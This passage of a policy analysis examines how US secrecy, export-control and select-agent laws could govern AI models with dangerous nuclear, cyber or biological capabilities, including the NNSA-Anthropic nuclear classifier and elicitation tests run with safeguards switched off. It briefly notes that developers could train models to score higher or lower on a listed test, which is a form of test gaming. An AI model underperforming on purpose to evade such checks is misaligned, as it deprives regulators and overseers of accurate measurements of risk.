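A sensible legal test would depend on how much the user has to add. If an ordinary question produces a correct weapon design, the model has, for practical purposes, revealed it. If a weapons physicist needs months of work with the model, software tools and extensive outside knowledge, most of the secret comes from the physicist. Calling the weights Restricted Data in that case would make it hard to explain why a university library is not. Elicitation tests could measure where a model falls between these cases.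 No court or published federal rule has adopted this legal test or any other for models, and Zhang and Henderson ask the government to publish thresholds.

### What happens when the developer finds out

Suppose a company's testers, who have no security clearances, ask its model about nuclear weapon design and get an answer that looks new and plausible. They can't tell whether it is right because the correct designs are secret. If it is right, the transcript may have become Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it.

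From then on, ordinary steps in a safety evaluation could be unlawful disclosures, such as sending the transcript to a colleague or an outside reviewer, or quoting it in the model's system card. The department's rules require anyone who holds material that may contain Restricted Data to get an official review before releasing it. If the weights count as such material, the company would need that review before publishing them.

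The test also weakens the company's argument that it had no reason to believe the model would disclose anything harmful in conversations with customers. Zhang and Henderson doubt that ignorance would have protected the company for long, since Warren more or less inferred "reason to believe" from the harm the article could do. They add that prosecutors could point to a developer's earlier public warnings about nuclear risk. But a record of the company's own model producing the design would be much stronger evidence than such warnings.

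The company also cannot count on a quick decision. When a government classifier finds no guidance that covers a document, the director of classification has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance already makes it secret and 90 days to rule on new information. The rules set no deadline for the Secretary's decision on private work. Publishing the answer and waiting for a reaction would not help either, because officials with access are not allowed to confirm whether something already in the open literature is accurate or secret.

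An honest tester is not an obvious target for prosecution, and the government has never brought such a case over a model. A company lawyer would still have good reason to tell testers to avoid the subject.

### Nuclear tests with the Energy Department

In practice, developers have either used only unclassified questions or asked people with clearances to do the testing. OpenAI took the first approach with o1, released in 2024. It wrote in the model's system card that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. OpenAI judged that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but noted that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department.

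Anthropic approached the Department of Energy and in April 2024 began working with its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported the tests that November, a month after a national security memorandum from President Biden gave the department a role in AI safety testing.

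Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that separate conversations about weapons development from those about energy, medicine or policy. The list was written so that uncleared staff could read it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. Because the agency could not share its secrets and the company could not share its users' conversations, NNSA and Anthropic checked the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts.

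The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were about weapons. Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so even a very low false alarm rate would produce many more false alarms than real detections. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that Anthropic had already deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. There it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless by analysing related conversations together. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

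The arrangement solved the problem of testers being unable to recognise a correct answer, and it turned secret knowledge into a classifier that an ordinary company could operate. It helped outsiders much less, because Anthropic published the classifier's accuracy but not how much nuclear help its models could give without the classifier. Buyers and legislators therefore still can't compare models.

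The arrangement also depends on goodwill, because a developer that loses access to the only people who can lawfully judge its results cannot replace them. After President Trump's order against Anthropic in February 2026, an NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor, a nuclear trade publication, that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

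### Secrecy orders on patents

Congress has found a less drastic way to keep private inventions secret. Quist notes that a 1917 statute let the head of the Patent Office do this for some privately developed patents, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the modern version. Defence agencies inspect patent applications that might harm national security if published. If an agency asks for secrecy, the Patent Office orders the inventor not to disclose the invention and withholds the patent.

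Each order normally lasts no more than a year, and the office can renew it only if the agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation for losses. An inventor who discloses the invention despite the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

Inventors under this Act know what is restricted, because each order names one invention and arrives before they have broken any rule. Orders come up for renewal every year, but agencies seem to renew most of them routinely. The number in force rose from about 5,100 in 2010 to about 6,000 in 2022. A time limit is a weak check if the agency that wants secrecy can extend the order by repeating its own opinion.

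The Act would rarely catch an AI model, because it depends on an inventor applying for a patent, and developers mostly protect weights by keeping them secret. A similar system for test findings would need another trigger for government review, such as a duty to report results above a stated level. Compensation would also be much harder to calculate for a model with millions of customers than for a single invention, and a government that had to pay it might wait too long to impose restrictions. This is a reason to restrict the dangerous details of a finding rather than the product.

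### What would carry over to cyber and biology

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They expect courts to treat such secrecy as a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only if the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Congress would have to pass a new statute first.

Automatic secrecy protects a discovery immediately, before any official has heard of it, so nobody may publish during the weeks a committee would take to meet. But it gives certainty mostly to the government. Quist quotes a former classification officer who said the words "born classified" give a professional classifier "unanswerable authority". The people who have to obey the rule can't read the guides that explain what it covers.

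The nuclear rule also started with an advantage that no law on hacking or biology could have. For years, almost all American knowledge of atomic weapons came from government laboratories, and the government also controlled the uranium. Secrecy only had to stop that knowledge from leaving the government, and a country that obtained it still needed an industry to use it. Knowledge of software flaws and pathogens comes from thousands of companies, universities and hospitals, and much of it is already published.

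In cybersecurity, the rule would do direct harm. A researcher who finds a flaw has to tell the software's maker, who has to send a fix to every user, and few of those people have security clearances. If the finding were born secret, telling the maker could be a crime. Anthropic and OpenAI's handling of their cryptographic findings shows that developers can involve the government early and withhold the details without such a rule. A statute might usefully add, at most, a short, enforceable ban on publishing an attack method while defenders prepare.

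The case for lasting secrecy is stronger in biology, since nobody can patch the human body and some laboratory methods would stay dangerous for decades. But a category as broad as "all data concerning" dangerous pathogens would also cover vaccine research and the reports doctors need during an outbreak. Congress faced this problem in 1946, when an early draft of the first Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted only technical know-how. Witnesses could not say where one ended and the other began, and Congress ended up controlling both.

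Voluntary agreements among scientists have sometimes worked better than automatic secrecy. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to review papers on nuclear fission, circulate sensitive ones privately and publish them later under their original dates, so that authors kept the credit. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured it wrongly, ruled it out and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. The arrangement worked because a small group held the knowledge and could recognise which results mattered. That is still roughly true of the most advanced AI laboratories, but not of everyone with an open-weight model.

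One exception within the nuclear system would suit AI better than the general rule. Quist describes how researchers may work openly on most new methods of separating isotopes until a method shows "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material, when secrecy begins. A rule for models could likewise leave general knowledge of chemistry or code alone and take effect when someone demonstrates that a model has a particular ability. It would have to protect the people who demonstrate this by letting them keep the record and show it to named officials without committing an offence.

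## Case-by-case rulings: deciding whether a product is a weapon in export law

The State Department expects about 300 requests a year for rulings on whether a particular product falls under arms-export law (*30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection*, 2026). Officials review one item at a time, consult other departments and send the applicant a written answer. This is much narrower than making a whole field of knowledge secret, and it looks suited to a model whose dangerous ability was discovered in a test. But officials decide mainly on what a product was designed for and how well it performs, and both are hard to establish for a general-purpose model.

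### Two systems of export control

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, military equipment and related technical data on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" products with both civilian and military uses. Commerce used the EAR for its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

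Exporters have to work out for themselves which system applies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells them to check the Munitions List first, and Commerce's own list only if the product isn't there. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how much stricter State's controls generally are. The table adds some features of the current rules.

| | EAR (Commerce) | ITAR (State) |
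|---|---|---|
| Licences | Many items need none for most destinations | Every destination needs one, with few exceptions |
| What officials weigh | Security, foreign policy and economic interests | Security and foreign policy come first |
| Sales to China | Possible for many items | Mostly prohibited |
| Registration | No general duty | Every US manufacturer must register, even one that never exports |
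| Items built into another product | Foreign products with a small share of US content usually escape control | The item normally stays under control inside the new product |

If State ruled that a model's weights were a defence article, the rule on built-in items would also apply American arms rules to a German firm's accounting program that contained weights licensed from the developer. The ITAR also cover "defence services", which include helping a foreign person use a defence article. State could probably argue that a developer provides such a service when its hosted model answers a foreign customer's prompts, and so avoid the dispute over whether giving hosted access counts as exporting the model.

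Foreign staff would need authorisation as well. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American labs at up to 70%. Fewer would be affected, because both systems treat permanent residents like citizens, but a lab could still lose many of the people who work on its best model. State can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice whenever it considers this "advisable".

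### Asking for a ruling

A commodity jurisdiction determination is the State Department's written ruling on whether the Munitions List covers a particular article or service. Under section 120.4 of Title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Commodity jurisdiction*), exporters use the procedure when they are unsure whether an item is covered or want the department to remove it from the list. Section 120.12 (eCFR, *General Policies and Processes*) describes the steps.

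Anyone may file a request, but State normally accepts one only from the manufacturer or someone with the manufacturer's written permission, because the manufacturer knows the product's design history and past sales. In early 2026 several members of the public objected that this prevents citizens from reporting products of concern, and State replied that they should send a tip instead. An outside laboratory that found a dangerous ability in somebody else's model would therefore have trouble getting a ruling. However, State makes exceptions when a manufacturer doesn't respond, and a US agency can file a request itself. A tip can also lead to a ruling. GAO describes a company that reported a competitor for exporting explosive detectors without State licences, which led State to rule that the detectors were under its control.

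The applicant fills in Form DS-4076, which the State Department estimates takes four hours on average. *Instructions for Preparing and Submitting Form DS-4076* requires the applicant to describe what the product does, who paid for its development, its military and civilian sales over the past five years, and any comparable products available abroad. For software, the applicant must also provide a flowchart of the architecture and explain whether the algorithms can be separated from the data. That last question is hard for the developer of a neural network to answer well. The form has no field for test conditions, so a developer would have to volunteer how much elicitation was used to get a score and whether the safeguards were running.

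The product can stay on sale during the review, but the State Department strongly encourages applicants to act as if the ITAR already applied, since an export during the review could turn out to be a violation. Keeping a hosted model on sale would spare customers a sudden shutdown like the one in June, but it would also leave a dangerous model available until the review ended.

Before it decides, State consults the Defense and Commerce departments, and other agencies and industry where appropriate. It must give the applicant a preliminary response within 10 working days. If it has not made a final ruling after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster treatment, but the rules set no deadline for that ruling. At the time of GAO's 2002 report, National Security Council guidance allowed a maximum of 95 days, and State exceeded that limit in 62% of its rulings between fiscal years 1998 and 2001.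 The causes included late advice from Defense and Commerce and disagreement over who should control the item.

An applicant who loses can appeal to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who has 30 days to answer in writing, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs. Applicants have much less recourse in court, because Section 120.20 excludes these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets companies challenge an agency's reasoning. The Arms Export Control Act separately bars courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defence article.

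### How officials decide

Under section 120.11, officials use the product's general characteristics to find the Munitions List category that seems to fit, and then look for a matching entry. Some entries name an item or describe its performance. Others are catch-all paragraphs for anything "specially designed" for a listed purpose.

Under section 120.41 of the eCFR, *Specially designed*, a product meets that description if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function in the control-list entry. The rule's example is an underwater vehicle built to dock with a submarine and carry divers. Software made for use in or with a defence article also counts.

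The definition excludes several kinds of product, including software that a company developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind. To rely on this exclusion, the company needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, contracts or marketing plans. Officials may also treat a company's "willful avoidance of facts" as evidence that it knew them.

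A product that matches no entry can still end up on the list. Section 120.3, in the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, lets State designate a product if its performance is equivalent to that of a listed article, or if it gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. The product then goes into Category XXI, which holds unlisted articles until State writes a proper entry. For equivalent performance, officials consider form, function and the history of the product's design and use. For a critical advantage, section 120.12 lists only function, performance and the controls that other countries impose. A wholly civilian history is therefore a weaker defence against Category XXI than against the ordinary entries.

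Under a note to section 120.3, a buyer's intended use, military or civilian, is not "by itself" a factor in deciding whether a product is a weapon. Use still matters as evidence of design, so the State Department collects sales figures and asks what the developer knew. A developer therefore can't escape control by selling only to hospitals, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't become a weapon just because an army buys it.

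### A general model goes through the steps

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with its own money, mainly to write software, and sells hosted access. The model never gets far into a simulated corporate network when given a plain prompt and a small token budget. Government testers then switch off the safeguards, add scaffolding and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. With these changes, the model takes over the whole network in six out of ten attempts. The company asks the State Department for a ruling.

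The first difficulty is that the Munitions List has no obvious category for a general model. Category XI(b) comes closest, since it covers software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collects, exploits or analyses information from the electromagnetic spectrum, whatever the transmission medium. On a broad reading, that could include tools for breaking into networks. Category XIII covers military and intelligence code-breaking software, and Category XVII covers articles that the government has classified, which a privately funded model normally isn't.

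Category XI(b) and the code-breaking entry both cover only products with a military or intelligence character, but the company built its model for programmers. The model's ability to attack networks came from the same training that taught it to write and repair code, so it is hard to identify any property "peculiarly responsible" for the attacks. The general-purpose exclusion would probably protect the company even so, provided that it kept its design records. A contract to adapt the model for an intelligence agency would weaken the company's position, at least for the adapted version.

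The State Department could turn to equivalent performance, but it would then have to specify the model's performance. That is harder than measuring a radar's range, because this model's success rate runs from zero to 60% depending on the prompt, the tools and the budget.

In the eCFR, Category VIII of the arms rules defines an aircraft's range as the maximum its design allows with full fuel tanks, ignoring any operational restrictions. By analogy, officials should judge a model by what testers can get it to do with strong elicitation and the safeguards off. That standard suits the risk that the model is stolen, but it is too harsh for a hosted product, because a chatbot's customer can't remove a filter nearly as easily as an aircraft's buyer can ignore an operational restriction. It would also have given Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same status, since they share an underlying model.

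A closer parallel is a note in Category XV, on spacecraft, under which an article that wasn't designed for use above 100 kilometres can become "space-qualified" by passing a test. The status applies only to the articles that pass, not to others from the same production run. So a test result can already change a product's legal status under arms-export law. Applied to AI models, the same approach would tie each ruling to one version with one set of weights. That would be accurate, but developers release new versions so often that State would need to make a new ruling every few weeks.

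This leaves the critical-advantage standard, under which the Director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy could place the model in Category XXI. A strong cyber result is directly relevant to this standard, and the model's civilian design is only a minor obstacle. But the regulation contains no number or test for "critical". The company could argue that open-weight models will reach the same level in about half a year, and that no advantage is critical if every foreign army can soon download an equivalent model. The State Department could answer that half a year is long enough to do damage. Neither argument is unreasonable, and an official applying the regulation would have to choose between them by judgement.

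### Satellites: fifteen years on the arms list

When officials label a civilian industry's products as weapons, the controls can extend to ordinary parts, as happened with commercial satellites. President Clinton moved communications satellites from the Munitions List to Commerce's list in 1996. In February of that year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from American satellite companies helped investigate, and a congressional inquiry later concluded that they had passed on know-how useful for missiles. Congress moved the satellites and their parts back to the Munitions List, effective March 1999.

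American manufacturers then lost business, though estimates of how much vary. The industry and its supporters in Congress often quoted a fall in the US share of world satellite exports from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Another popular estimate put the American share of satellite manufacturing at 83% in 1999 and about 50% in 2008. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. When Commerce surveyed space companies about 2009 to 2012, they blamed the ITAR for about $1 billion to $2 billion in lost export sales. Even the higher figure, averaged per year, is only about a quarter of the trade group's yearly estimate.

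The cause is just as uncertain. The series that starts in 1995 includes four years before the law took effect. European manufacturers were improving with help from their governments, the telecommunications boom ended in 2001, and the world orders so few large satellites that a handful of contracts can change the shares a lot. Still, it is hard to explain without the arms rules why a French manufacturer began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which had no American parts under State's control and which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. Buyers had evidently started to see American parts as a drawback.

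The transfer also left companies unsure which controls applied to their products. GAO found that more than 30 requests about space-related items were on hold in 2002 because State and Commerce disagreed and the National Security Council had stepped in. Meanwhile, the companies that made the requests were exporting their items under different controls. Congress let the president loosen the rules in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's jurisdiction in November 2014.

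Foreign AI developers made a similar sales pitch after June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce letter and promoted its borderless access. They present these releases as responses to American policy, but only the advertising could have been a response, because leading models take too long to train. They also cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures have the same weakness as the satellite statistics. Most of the growth presumably came before the June control, so it is weak evidence of the control's effect.

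### Encryption and the student who asked first

For much of the 1990s, the Munitions List covered ordinary encryption software as well as military equipment. Exporters could get fairly easy approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, short enough for a computer to try every possible key. The limit was clear but became outdated. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

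In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control of commercial encryption exports move to the Commerce Department, and the new rules took effect at the end of December. Military encryption stayed on the arms list. Commerce still limited key length, and for a time it allowed 56-bit exports mainly by companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Meanwhile, in 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the remaining limits on retail products.

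In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked State whether the earlier rules required him to get a licence to publish his work on Snuffle, a short program he had written that turns a hash function into a method of encryption. The rules mostly did not restrict hash functions, which reduce data to a short code that is very hard to reverse, but State ruled that Snuffle was a munition. He asked again in 1993, listing a paper, the source code and some instructions separately, and received the same answer for all of them. State did not write that the paper was free to publish until after he sued in 1995. His September 1993 appeal within the department was still undecided two and a half years later.

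Judge Marilyn Patel first held that the ban on judicial review didn't prevent her from hearing constitutional claims. In December 1996 she ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint on speech because it lacked a time limit, clear standards and prompt court review. Control of encryption exports was then moving to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too and won again. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did, and the lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final appellate ruling.

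A developer today could therefore bring a free-speech claim against a ruling on its weights, but would find it much harder to get a judge to review whether the State Department had misread a cyber test. This gap is serious because mistakes in rulings on models are likely to be about the tests.

Snuffle resembles the scaffolding that turns a general model into an attack tool. In both cases, a small piece of code makes an unrestricted tool do something the law restricts. The State Department restricted the small piece, which anyone with some skill could rewrite. Restricting the general tool would have worked better, but it would also have blocked far more harmless use.

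### The 0Y521 holding category

In 2012 Commerce created a less strict counterpart to Category XXI, the 0Y521 series, which temporarily lists items that its control list doesn't yet describe but that officials think they should control. State and Defense must agree to each listing. The item must also give the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, unless foreign policy reasons justify the control. Exporters then need a licence for every destination except Canada. Commerce publishes a description of the item and has a year to give it a permanent entry on the control list. It can normally extend the temporary listing twice, by a year each time. If the item still has no permanent entry when the listing expires, it leaves the series.

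In January 2020 Commerce used the series to list AI software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. The listing described the software by its features: an interface for marking examples of an object, a step that evens out differences in scale and colour, and a neural network that learns to find the object. A company could tell from this description whether its product was covered. But the description fits software built for one task, and a general model that can analyse the same images might have none of those features.

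Mayer Brown suggested using category 0Y521 to publish technical limits on AI models. Unlike the June letter, a 0Y521 listing would need the agreement of two other departments and would expire unless somebody acted.

The hard part is choosing the limits. A limit based on training computation would soon be outdated, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys was. A test score would measure the danger more directly, provided that the listing specifies the test, the tools, the budget and whether the safeguards are running. But developers could then train their models to score higher or lower on that test. It is probably best to use computation only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, and to require a licence above a stated score. Even then, the listing would not settle whether hosted access is an export, and it would not control published weights.

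### What the procedure offers, and what it costs

Commerce's record of working alone is the best argument for a ruling by several agencies. Commerce runs a separate service that tells companies how their products are classified on its own list. GAO found that Commerce completed 12,457 such requests between fiscal years 1998 and 2001 and referred only 40 to State and Defense. At least 250 more seemed to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral. In several cases Commerce wrongly issued classifications for items under State's control, including equipment for analysing missile tests. Its officials believed they had enough experience to manage without advice. Commerce also consulted no other department before the June letter, and a second opinion from Defense might have shown whether Amazon's bypass was as serious as officials feared.

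An applicant for a commodity jurisdiction ruling knows in advance which factors count, gets a written decision and can appeal. According to the State Department's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission*, State generally publishes the manufacturer, the product, a short description, the result and the date. That list does not include the reasoning, so a second developer can see that State ruled against a similar product but not which property led to the ruling. The reasoning would be the most useful part for AI models, because the next product is always slightly different.

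Only three people at State process the roughly 300 requests a year, at a total cost of about $422,000. They can call on experts elsewhere, but a dispute over elicitation might need weeks of new testing. GAO recommended in 2002 that the departments match their staff to their deadlines, and it reports that Defense then assigned one more person to these reviews.

Commerce has more people and far more work. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, in 62 days on average. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer, so the official average is the better guide to a typical case. But even 62 days is a long time for a product that competitors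 may overtake within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS had not assessed its long-term staffing needs despite a growing workload.

Numbers like these make individual licences for hosted access impractical. Requiring licences for even one in a thousand of Fable 5's foreign users could give the bureau more applications than it can handle. Any workable control would need broad exemptions for ordinary users, so most of the protection would still come from the developer's filters and account checks.

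A weapons label can also spread to items it doesn't fit, and it is hard to remove. DSCA's *Security Cooperation and Security Assistance Advisory* (2023), from the Defense Department agency that manages arms sales to allies, reported that department staff were using Category XXI of the Munitions List for items that belonged in other categories or weren't on the list at all. The export filing system now requires a code from the State Department before anyone can use the category. A single State Department official can put an item into Category XXI, but taking one off the Munitions List requires at least 30 days' notice to Congress.

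Category XXI has no expiry date, and temporary changes elsewhere on the list tend to be extended. In July 2015 the State Department changed the wording of Category XI(b), the entry for intelligence software, because exporters might have read an earlier revision as leaving out some analytical programs. The change was due to expire at the end of that year, but the department has extended it repeatedly, and the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) now keeps it in force until August 2028. If the department ever uses Category XXI for a model, it should name the version, set an expiry date for the designation, and publish enough of its reasoning for the next developer to follow.

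## Published lists: how dangerous germs and toxins are controlled

The US government publishes a list of germs and toxins that could do severe harm, and anyone who wants to keep one of these "select agents" must register and meet security rules. Unlike export law, these rules apply even to an American laboratory that shares nothing with foreigners, so they are the closest existing parallel to a duty to guard a dangerous model's weights.

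### From a mail-order purchase to a national register

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. No law prohibited him from owning them. Harris had used a false letterhead and eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015).

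In 1996 Congress ordered a list of dangerous agents, but the first rules covered only laboratories that shipped or received one. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the FBI asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which laboratories held the bacterium. CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had made no transfers since April 1997 did not have to register. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the registration requirement to laboratories that possessed or used a listed agent. A rule that covered AI models only when they were transferred, as an export licence does, would leave the same gap. Officials might not know who held dangerous model weights until somebody applied to send them abroad.

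### How an agent gets on the list

The 2002 Act tells the Health Secretary to list every agent or toxin that could be a "severe threat" to the public's health and safety. According to the statute's text on the legal site FindLaw, the Secretary must consider:

- the effect of exposure on human health;
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether drugs and vaccines exist and how well they work;
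- any other criteria the Secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

The Act sets no numerical threshold and does not weight the criteria. CDC, which runs the list for the Secretary, said in the Federal Register (2024) that it also considers factors such as the death rate, how long the agent survives in air, and how easy it is to produce or genetically alter. Because the criteria include treatment, an agent can become a weaker candidate for the list when treatments improve, even if the agent itself stays the same. A list of AI models could similarly consider how well defenders can now cope with an attack.

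The Secretary must consult other departments and scientific experts, and must review and republish the list at least every two years. CDC usually invites public comment before it changes an entry.

The Agriculture Department keeps a parallel list for diseases of animals and plants. Its statute, published by govinfo, requires the department to consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. The health statute has no such test and only requires that agents remain suitably available for research and other legitimate purposes. The agricultural test would suit AI better, because restricting a model can take a tool away from people who repair software or develop vaccines.

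The first list had a little over 40 entries. *Trimming tiers*, an article on reducing the risk from select agents, reports that the list had grown to 79 by 2008, partly because the 2002 Act added animal and plant diseases. The same controls applied to every agent, and scientists complained that this made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly hard. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to create a top group, Tier 1, for agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. The current federal rules, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, have 36 entries for human health and eight that CDC shares with the Agriculture Department. Thirteen of these 44 are in Tier 1, including anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox.

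### What registration requires

| | Every listed agent | Added for Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Covers one site, named agents and named activities, for up to three years | – |
| Staff | Federal security check before anyone gets access; approval lasts up to three years | Employer assesses each person's suitability beforehand and continues to monitor it |
| Premises | Written security plan, locked storage, yearly drills | Three barriers, an intrusion alarm, and either responders within 15 minutes or barriers that hold until they come |
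| Transfers | Normally only to a registered recipient, with approval in advance | – |
| Inspections | At any time, without notice | – |

*Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the staff check, in which an employee submits a form and fingerprints for the FBI to review. Under the regulations, people have access if they possess an agent or can gain possession of it. Applied to AI, that definition would cover engineers who could copy a model's weights but not customers who only send it questions. By the end of 2012, the programme had approved about 13,000 people at more than 400 facilities. A system of that size could handle a leading developer's staff and data centres, but not the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5.

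The regulations exempt products that have passed the ordinary approval process, such as medicines that contain a listed toxin, as long as people use them as approved. A clinic therefore needs no registration for approved botulinum toxin injections. The Health Secretary can withdraw the exemption by order if safety requires it. A rule for AI models could similarly list the weights and exempt a hosted product whose safeguards had passed a test. In June 2026, such a rule would have allowed different treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though they share an underlying model.

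Two other features compare well with the government's handling of AI so far. First, the list and its criteria are public, while the law protects details of which laboratory holds which germs or toxins, nearly the reverse of the unpublished AI framework of August 2026. Second, a laboratory that loses its registration can appeal within 30 days. The statute treats the Secretary's answer as final agency action, so the laboratory can then seek ordinary court review, which is not available for State Department rulings on arms exports.

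### An urgent listing in 2021

In November 2021 CDC added certain laboratory-made hybrids, called chimeric viruses, to the list without taking comments first. These are made by moving genes for virulence from the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak into SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19. The older virus was already on the list, but SARS-CoV-2 was not. CDC worried that a hybrid might spread like COVID-19 and make people as ill as SARS did.

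CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) took effect on 17 November, the day it was published. Agencies may skip advance public comment for "good cause", and CDC did so on the grounds that nobody was overseeing these experiments and that it could not predict how infectious or virulent the hybrids would be. The public could still comment until 18 January 2022. Anyone who already had a hybrid had to report it by 17 December and complete registration by 15 February 2022. Anyone who wanted to make a new one needed CDC's approval first.

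CDC acted because it could not rule out a danger, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But CDC's procedure was far more open than the one Commerce used for the June 2026 letter. CDC published its reasons, applied the same rules to every laboratory, and gave existing holders time to comply.

The hybrids were also easier to list than a commercial model would be, because listing them disrupted very little. CDC reported in the Federal Register (2023) that no laboratory had asked to register for them by September 2022, perhaps because nobody had planned such work or because the rule put people off. CDC estimated that a medium-sized laboratory new to the programme would spend about $79,000 in its first year, and that one already registered would need about $67 of staff time to amend its paperwork. A commercial model can have millions of users before anyone proposes to list it.

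The rule's wording caused more trouble than its speed. Only three people commented, and two of them asked CDC to define its terms, including "virulence factor". CDC agreed, and in March 2023, more than fifteen months after the rule took effect, it defined virulence factors as genes or gene modifications "associated with virulence". That definition is nearly circular, so CDC also provided examples. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Agriculture Department run together, warns that its list of examples is "not all-inclusive". An entry for AI models with "advanced cyber capabilities" would immediately raise the same question of what the term covers.

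### Getting off the list

A laboratory can ask CDC in writing, with scientific evidence, to exclude a weakened strain of a listed germ or a less potent form of a listed toxin from the controls. The Health Secretary decides whether it still poses a severe threat. An exclusion takes effect when the applicant is notified, and the programme publishes it online. If anyone later restores or enhances the strain's virulence, the full rules apply again.

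This kind of exclusion would work quite well for a model from which the developer had removed dangerous knowledge. The developer would apply for the exclusion with test results, and any version retrained to recover that knowledge would be controlled again. But retraining an open-weight model needs no special laboratory and may leave no trace an inspector could find. An exclusion therefore makes most sense for weights that stay with the developer.

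Removing a whole species from the list takes much longer. *Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, a livestock disease that people sometimes catch. In March 2020, CDC asked for views on removing the three listed species. Of the 335 comments it received, 325 supported removing at least one species and two favoured keeping them all. Commenters said the controls had slowed work on better tests and wildlife vaccines and had discouraged people from entering the field. An advisory committee met seven times that year. CDC proposed the removal in January 2024 because brucellosis has low mortality, rarely spreads between people and can be treated effectively. The removal took effect on 16 January 2025.

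The pandemic presumably explains some of the delay, but a nearly unopposed change still took almost five years. An earlier review was also slow, and it ended in January 2017 when CDC decided not to finalise its proposed changes to the list "at this time". A duty to review entries every two years doesn't require officials to act on what they find. At that pace, a model would stay listed long after anybody could download something better, so entries for models should lapse unless officials renew them with reasons.

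Reviews can also tighten controls. In the rule that removed *Brucella*, CDC moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1. It also kept the bacteria that make botulinum toxin in Tier 1, after proposing to remove them.

### A duty that starts with a finding

A hospital laboratory doesn't know what is in a patient's sample until it looks. If it had to register before it could lawfully find plague, most hospitals could not test for plague. The regulations therefore exempt an unregistered laboratory that identifies a listed agent in a specimen sent for diagnosis or verification, provided that it does the following:

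- It secures the agent against theft, loss and release, and reports any that occurs.
- It reports the identification to CDC or the Agriculture Department's inspection service, to whoever provided the specimen, and to other authorities where the law requires. The official form is due within seven calendar days. For certain agents, including anthrax, Ebola and plague, the laboratory must also report immediately by telephone, fax or email.
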